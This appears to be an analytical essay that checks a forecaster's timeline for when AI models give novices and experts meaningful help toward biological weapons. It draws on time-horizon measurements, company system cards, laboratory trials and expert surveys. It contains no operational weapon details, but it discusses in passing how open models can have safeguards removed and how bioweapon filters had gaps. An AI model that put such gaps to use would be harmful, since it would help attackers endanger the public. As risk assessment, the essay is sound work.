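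The two companies' thresholds match well for novices and less closely for experts. Anthropic's CBRN-4 was about state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own expert teams, and a model could reach it just by greatly speeding up work they already did. A model reached OpenAI's Critical level if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement, even for a known threat. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold and not the other's, so anyone who checks the late-2026 date against company announcements will have to choose which threshold counts.

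Ånestrand added the two cells the companies leave out. Even a capable terrorist group that recruits a few experts would struggle to assemble a full team, and basic support could fill the gaps. Advanced support for novices would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt something new.

Ånestrand meant the dates to help estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and he took his risk figures from a survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3% a year without new AI capabilities. It rose to 1.5% if AI achieved a result that Ånestrand treats as a sign of basic support for experts, and to 2.3% if AI achieved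 a set of results he treats as signs of basic support for novices. The generalists' estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7% and 3% under the same two conditions.

The two groups would care about different dates. The biologists attribute more than half of the increase to basic support for experts, while the generalists attribute nearly all of it to basic support for novices. Ånestrand cites no risk estimate for advanced support, the threshold he dates from AGI.

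### From an AGI date to a threshold date

His case for early 2028 rests on a comparison. Imagine an expert virologist who guides a small group of biology graduates through new research, using only phone calls, emails and video meetings. This would be hard for the expert, because some steps are much easier to show than to describe. Ånestrand reasons that an AI able to do it would be close to AGI, by which he means AI that matches humans in intelligence. The threshold should therefore come shortly before AGI:

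threshold date = AGI date − lead

His AGI median was 2028, and he was too unsure to name a month. He did not explain how he arrived at that year, but referred readers to *AI 2027* and the 80,000 Hours article. He also did not say how long the lead would be. If "2028" means the middle of the year and "early 2028" means the end of February, the lead is four months.

With a fixed lead, the same rule works for probabilities:

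chance of the threshold by date t = chance of AGI by (t + lead)

The formula moves the whole AGI curve four months earlier and keeps its shape. The next table applies it to other AGI dates, and the last column replaces the fixed lead with a proportional one. Ånestrand's four months were about a ninth of the 35 months from August 2025 to mid-2028. If faster progress shortens every stage equally, the lead should stay at a ninth of the wait.

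| AGI forecast | AGI date | Threshold with a four-month lead | Threshold with a lead of a ninth of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand, 2025 | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, as Ånestrand reads it | May 2027 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Mid-2033 | Early 2033 | Autumn 2032 |

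The choice of AGI forecast moves the threshold by about six years, while the choice of lead moves it by a few months. The derived date therefore depends mostly on the AGI forecast. Only the lead reflects anything specific to biology, and it is the one number Ånestrand did not estimate.

Ånestrand's reading of *AI 2027* suggests that the lead isn't fixed. When a commenter asked how the scenario's AI systems matched his thresholds, he said that Agent-3, which arrives in March 2027, could probably enable novices to design new weapons. That is two months before his date for AGI in the scenario, consistent with the proportional lead.

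The third row uses Lifland and colleagues' forecast of top-expert-dominating AI, a milestone harder to reach than Ånestrand's AGI. They give a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028 if nobody slows development. With a four-month lead, that becomes the same chance of advanced support for novices by the end of August 2027. But the lead before a harder milestone should be longer, so the threshold should come earlier than August.

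The Metaculus row has a similar problem, because passing its robotics tests requires physical skills that remote guidance doesn't. So a lead chosen for one definition of AGI can't simply be reused with another.

The Metaculus date also makes the gap between the last two thresholds oddly long, compared with a little over a year in Ånestrand's version. Advanced support for experts stays in late 2026, since it does not depend on AGI, but advanced support for novices moves to 2033. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 would have to explain why AI that can help experts with new research needs six more years before it can help novices. There could be good reasons, such as the need for hands-on skill, but they would also be reasons to doubt a four-month lead.

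### How uncertain is the lead?

Forecasters are unsure even of the gaps between AI milestones that don't depend on laboratory work. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead adjusted the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He gave equal probability to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the model's runs, to allow for delays the model might have missed. A lead for biology isn't based on anything comparable to the detailed simulation of AI research that Halstead was adjusting, so a single value of four months is far too precise.

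If the lead is uncertain, the chance of reaching the threshold by a given date is an average over the possible leads. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 65% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and that the lead is equally likely to be zero, one year or three years. The chance that AI can give novices advanced support by the end of 2027 is then

(50% + 65% + 80%) / 3 = 65%

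The lead may also be negative, with the threshold arriving after AGI. If we replace the zero-lead case with one in which the threshold arrives a year after AGI, the first term becomes the chance of AGI by the end of 2026, which is close to zero, and the average falls to 48%. These numbers are invented, but they show that uncertainty about the lead alone can change the answer by 17 points.

A single median doesn't show any of this. Ånestrand says repeatedly that he is very uncertain, but he doesn't give the date by which the chance reaches 10%, which a government would want when deciding how soon to prepare.

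### Where late 2026 comes from

For advanced support for experts, Ånestrand found the companies' tests of little use, since most of them measured help for novices. He turned to METR's time horizon instead and asked when AI would reliably complete tasks that take people eight hours. The calculation has three steps:

1. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Two doublings bring this to about nine hours. At four months per doubling, AI passes eight hours at 50% success around April 2026.
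2. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an eight-hour horizon at 80% success requires a 50% horizon of 32 hours.
3. Going from eight hours to 32 takes two more doublings, or eight months, which gives December 2026.

The ratio in the second step was already too favourable when he used it. When METR published its GPT-5 result, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. That is 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Eight hours is 4.3 doublings from 25 minutes, which changes the date to January 2027.

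Later models had gaps between their 50% and 80% horizons that were as wide or wider. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, so the ratio for Opus 4.6 was at least eight. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at least five. In METR's formula, a ratio of four means a slope (β) of 1, and a ratio of eight means a slope of 0.67. Part of the widening may come from the measurement. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* compared that model's wide gap with Grok 4's and suspected that odd failures on very short tasks had distorted the fitted curve.

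If the true ratio is eight, AI needs one more doubling than Ånestrand assumed, and the projected date moves from December 2026 to April 2027. But the 50% horizon also grew faster than he expected. A forecasting platform he cited gave a 69% chance of an eight-hour horizon by August 2026, and Opus 4.6's estimated horizon passed that mark in February. That estimate was rough, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the record horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

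The two errors roughly cancel. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in September was about 40 hours. Dividing that by 4, 5.5 or 8 gives an 80% horizon of about 10, 7 or 5 hours, respectively. Even the 5-hour horizon would reach eight hours by early December at the current pace. The lower figure of about three hours comes from METR's older, saturated tasks. December 2026 has turned out about right as a forecast about software.

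### Is software a fair stand-in for biology?

That success matters only if completing an eight-hour software task indicates an ability to help a biologist. Ånestrand argues that an AI which reliably does a day of expert work could automate much of a research project cheaply and quickly, even if it were less intelligent than the expert. He also calls time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological capability, and asks what would count as "significant" help. It might mean doing the work twice as fast or for half the money.

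METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in biological research are k times shorter than in software but double at the same rate, the delay is

4 months × log₂(k)

| How much shorter horizons are in biology | Delay | Advanced support for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same as software | None | December 2026 |
| 4 times | 8 months | August 2027 |
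| 10 times | 13 months | January 2028 |
| 40 times | 21 months | September 2028 |
| 100 times | 27 months | Early 2029 |

The last two factors are the range METR found for using a computer by sight. They are not estimates for biology, and Ånestrand offers none. But if the factor is above about 12, experts would get advanced support later than his date for novices. That would be strange, because an AI that can steer novices through new research could presumably help experts too. His two dates are consistent only if biology is not far behind software, or if AGI comes later than he thought. The date for experts also moves later, to the middle of 2028, if they need help with month-long tasks instead of eight-hour ones.

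Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which is a reason to expect biology to lag. Testing a program may take seconds, while an experiment on living cells can take days or weeks and still give an ambiguous result. The assumption that horizons in biology double every four months may therefore be as doubtful as the starting point.

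The proxy works best for experts. A trained biologist can do the laboratory work and judge the results, which leaves the AI with reading, planning, data analysis and code. Those tasks are much closer to what METR measures, so k may be small for them. Using the proxy for novices would be much riskier.

Asking people directly about biology has not worked better so far. Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the AI capabilities it described no earlier than 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that AI had already reached some of them. In Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025), the forecast for the Critical level is based on only one person's answer. It is 16 August 2027, about eight months after Ånestrand's date for advanced support for experts.

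### Hands-on skill

The example of the virologist on the telephone may be a better argument for a later date than for the one Ånestrand chose. The virologist has human intelligence and years of training, but still finds it hard to pass on physical skill from a distance. An AI that only matched the virologist would have the same difficulty. On this reading, AGI isn't enough to reach the threshold, so the threshold comes after AGI and the lead is negative.

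*To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* treats this tacit knowledge, which laboratory work requires but written protocols leave out, as a limit on how much AI can help. It counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, likewise warns that information alone may not overcome practical requirements such as access to a laboratory. It recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. Passing the threshold is therefore a warning, which may come well before any real danger.

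However, an AI tutor has advantages over the virologist. It is always available, can answer the same question repeatedly, and can draw on more specialities than any one person has studied. AI's abilities are also very uneven, so a model might become an excellent guide to biological research years, rather than months, before it is good at ordinary office work.

Both arguments are plausible, but one implies that the threshold comes before AGI and the other that it comes after. "Shortly before" is a reasonable compromise, but no measurement supports it.

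### Specialised tools and open models

Ånestrand's dates cover only general-purpose AI such as language models. He left biological design tools, which are AI systems built for tasks in biology, for a possible later post. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) also treats the two separately. It says language models might give people information and help them plan, while biological design tools might help them make something new. It found the research on both immature and often speculative.

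The omission matters most for advanced support, since new designs are what the specialised tools are for. If either route is enough, the threshold arrives with whichever comes first. Suppose that general models have a 30% chance of providing advanced support to experts by some date, and specialised tools have a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

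General models and specialised biological tools are probably not independent, because a general model that can operate the tools makes them useful to more people. But an AGI date is a poor guide to when the tools will improve, since they can do so without any progress towards general intelligence. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* says that many of the high-risk tools are fully open source, so a company's safeguards on its chatbot would not cover them.

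The dates also refer to the best models in existence, which attackers may not be able to use. In his comments, Ånestrand points out that models anyone can download are a few months behind the best ones, and that he hopes even reckless companies would hesitate to release something as capable as Agent-3. The date that matters for misuse without safeguards is therefore

AGI date − lead + access delay

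If AGI arrives in mid-2028, models reach the relevant biological capability four months earlier, and access to it follows seven months after that, the biorisk threshold falls in autumn 2028. Seven months is roughly how far the best Chinese models were behind the leading ones in the summer of 2026. The access delay would be shorter if someone stole a leading model or got round its safeguards, and much longer if developers stopped releasing their most capable models.

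## How the biorisk timeline compares with the evidence

Ånestrand's date for basic support for experts has held up best of his four. His date for basic support for novices fits AI companies' decisions better than the results of the largest laboratory trial. His date for advanced support for experts depends on a definition that Anthropic has since changed. He doesn't expect advanced support for novices until early 2028.

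### Helping experts with known threats

The clearest sign in mid-2025 that AI could help experts was its score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions chosen to suit each one. OpenAI had also said that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

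The best scores have risen only moderately since. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The VCT now barely distinguishes the leading models. On the current version, Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 59% to 55%, but on the previous version Opus 5 led by 59% to 56%.

Anthropic also asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. That is close to what Ånestrand meant by basic support, so the date is hard to dispute, but the evidence for it is written answers and expert opinion.

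A trial with experts in a laboratory would be better evidence. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will become dangerous first. But METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

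### When did AI reach the novice threshold?

Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, three months before Ånestrand wrote. It did so because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the novice threshold, according to the model's *System card* (2025). OpenAI took the same precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

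Anthropic's judgments have become firmer since then, at least about novices:

| Model | Date | Help for novices with known weapons | Help for experts with new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule it out | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Likely reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but much less clearly than before |
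| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

The April entry comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Even in September, Anthropic was less sure than the table suggests. It states in the summary of its system card that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, but says in the main text that it is hard to be fully confident and that it is making a conservative assumption.

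Ånestrand's "late 2025" is therefore half a year after the first precaution and a few months before Anthropic thought the threshold had probably been crossed. The difference between taking a precaution and finding that a model had crossed the threshold confused forecasters at the time. Forecasters on a platform he cited gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a model at AI Safety Level 3 by the end of 2025, although Opus 4 was already running under Level 3 safeguards. Presumably they didn't think a precaution counted.

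There may never be a clear date. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall level of risk.

### A planning trial that is hard to read

One reason for the May 2025 precaution was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a control group. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 5 times, so it judged the risk acceptable, but it considered 2.53 too high to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

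Epoch AI found these numbers confusing. The control group scored 25%, so the group with AI would have needed five times as much, or 125%, to reach the level of concern. Either the scale went above 100%, or no result could have reached that level. Anthropic did not explain where the factor of 5 came from or state how much experience the participants had. A similar trial by Meta with Llama 3 found no significant benefit, but Llama 3 was a much weaker model.

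### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, which takes much more than writing a plan. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to the internet, and gave a randomly chosen half of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well, with safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without an instructor on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus.

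Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the main result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. It seems likely that these models gave these users a modest benefit, and unlikely that the benefit was very large.

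The result surprised most of the specialists, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. It is also relevant to one of Ånestrand's indicators for the novice threshold, which was AI helping 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, but 5.2% falls short of that. The indicator is also flawed because a plain percentage doesn't measure the difference AI makes, which is what matters, and 6.6% of the control group managed the core tasks without AI.

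### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Novices with AI look far more capable on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that they were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and even beat experts.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language, so the hard part of working out what to ask is already done. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the answer. In one core task of the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order correctly.

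Scoring matters as well. Someone who can do two of three necessary tasks gets 67% on a test and fails the project.

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills such as handling cells are easier to copy from a video than from text. During the trial, confidence in AI fell among participants who had access to it and rose among those who didn't.

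Some participants may just have used AI badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But participants who used it more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to make this comparison.

It is unclear whether the trial understates the danger from AI. A determined group could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using the models, and use newer ones than the trial's, which are more than a year old. On the other hand, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did separate tasks, so they didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. For mid-2025, the trial is still much better evidence than the VCT, and it suggests that "late 2025" was too early if basic support means that novices succeed much more often.

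### Helping experts with new weapons

Ånestrand tied this date, late 2026, to Anthropic's CBRN-4, which a model could reach by greatly speeding up a state programme's existing work. Anthropic's current threshold, CB-2, is narrower. A model reaches it only by standing in for one of a few world-leading experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording leaves out every other way AI could help.

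Whether the forecast was right depends on which definition of the threshold is used. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to the 2025 definition, six months ahead of Ånestrand's date. Under the current definition, no Claude model has reached the threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating in September, but the rating was for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so it doesn't settle the question for biology.

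The result that looks most like CB-2 comes from a defensive exercise in the September system card. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

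So AI can replace some scarce expertise, at least on paper and for people who already have a doctorate in biology. Anthropic argues that the model does not meet CB-2 because it rarely has new ideas, is too optimistic about its own plans and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten or turned out to be guesses.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results for Mythos 5.2, which are mixed. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours with the model would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model therefore made the work about seven times as fast. Ånestrand had wondered whether "significant" support might mean twice as fast, and by that standard AI has passed the threshold for planning and analysis. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz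 agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, though he asks what score would have been high enough and doubts that these methods will detect when a model reaches CB-2.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticizes how Anthropic reached it. The decision may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and no outside body checked it. The reviewers estimate that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

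Anthropic put extra restrictions on biology research in Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* cites this as a reason to define intermediate levels based on which obstacles AI has removed. Such levels would also be easier to forecast, since each would concern only one obstacle.

The September system card offers a little evidence on advanced support for novices. Anthropic asked some of its STEM fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to attempt a new design with the model. Their plans were marginally feasible, with large gaps in the practical parts, and the fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. People without that knowledge would presumably do worse. AI would have to improve a lot in about fifteen months to meet the early 2028 date.

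### From a capability to a risk

None of these dates marks a catastrophe or even a large rise in the chance of one. The best-known attempt to connect AI capabilities to that chance is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the survey behind Ånestrand's risk figures. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. At those rates, the chance over ten years would be 3% or 14%.

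The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

We can't conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because someone who thought the result was five years away probably imagined an AI that had also improved in many other ways by then. The actual model was very good at the test but, a few months later, made little measurable difference to novices in a laboratory. The experts' answers also don't fit together well. They gave a lower risk, 1.25%, for a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, which sounds much worse than a high test score, so small differences between their estimates probably mean little.

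The survey's most hopeful estimate, 0.4%, is the reduced figure for the 1.25% scenario. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions it after the rise to 1.5%, so readers can easily mistake it for a reduction from that figure. The estimate assumes compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also assumes that the leading models are closed, meaning that nobody outside the company can download them, and that companies protect them against attempts to get round their safeguards. Developers still release capable open models, so the experts' 0.4% estimate does not yet apply.

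A simple calculation shows how much lies between capability and risk. Suppose that AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by u, that a share a of attackers can get its unrestricted help, and that the number of attempts stays the same. The total risk is then multiplied by

1 + a × (u − 1)

If half of the attackers have access and u is 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task, the risk rises by a fifth. The experts' figures imply a fivefold rise, which would require u to be 9 if the number of attempts stayed the same. More attempts could also produce that rise, and Ånestrand considers them likely because a project with a better chance of success is more tempting.

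Access depends on the safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model sold in two forms: Fable, which anyone can use and has strong biology safeguards, and Mythos, which is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. The first Fable blocked almost all questions about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August but still bars work such as virology and toxicology.

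Safeguards can also have gaps unrelated to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the company introduced them. Anthropic called the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in April and "low, but still not negligible" in September.

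Intent is harder to measure, but there is evidence of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026, Anthropic published case studies of scientific researchers misusing its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. These attempts don't show how much the models helped, but they involved trained scientists, the group for whom the evidence of useful help is strongest.

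Safeguards matter much less for open models, because users can remove them. Ånestrand thought open models had probably reached basic support for experts by the summer of 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic thought had likely crossed the novice threshold. If open models are still about seven months behind the best closed ones, they reached its level in about November 2026. That lag comes from general benchmarks and could be longer or shorter in biology.
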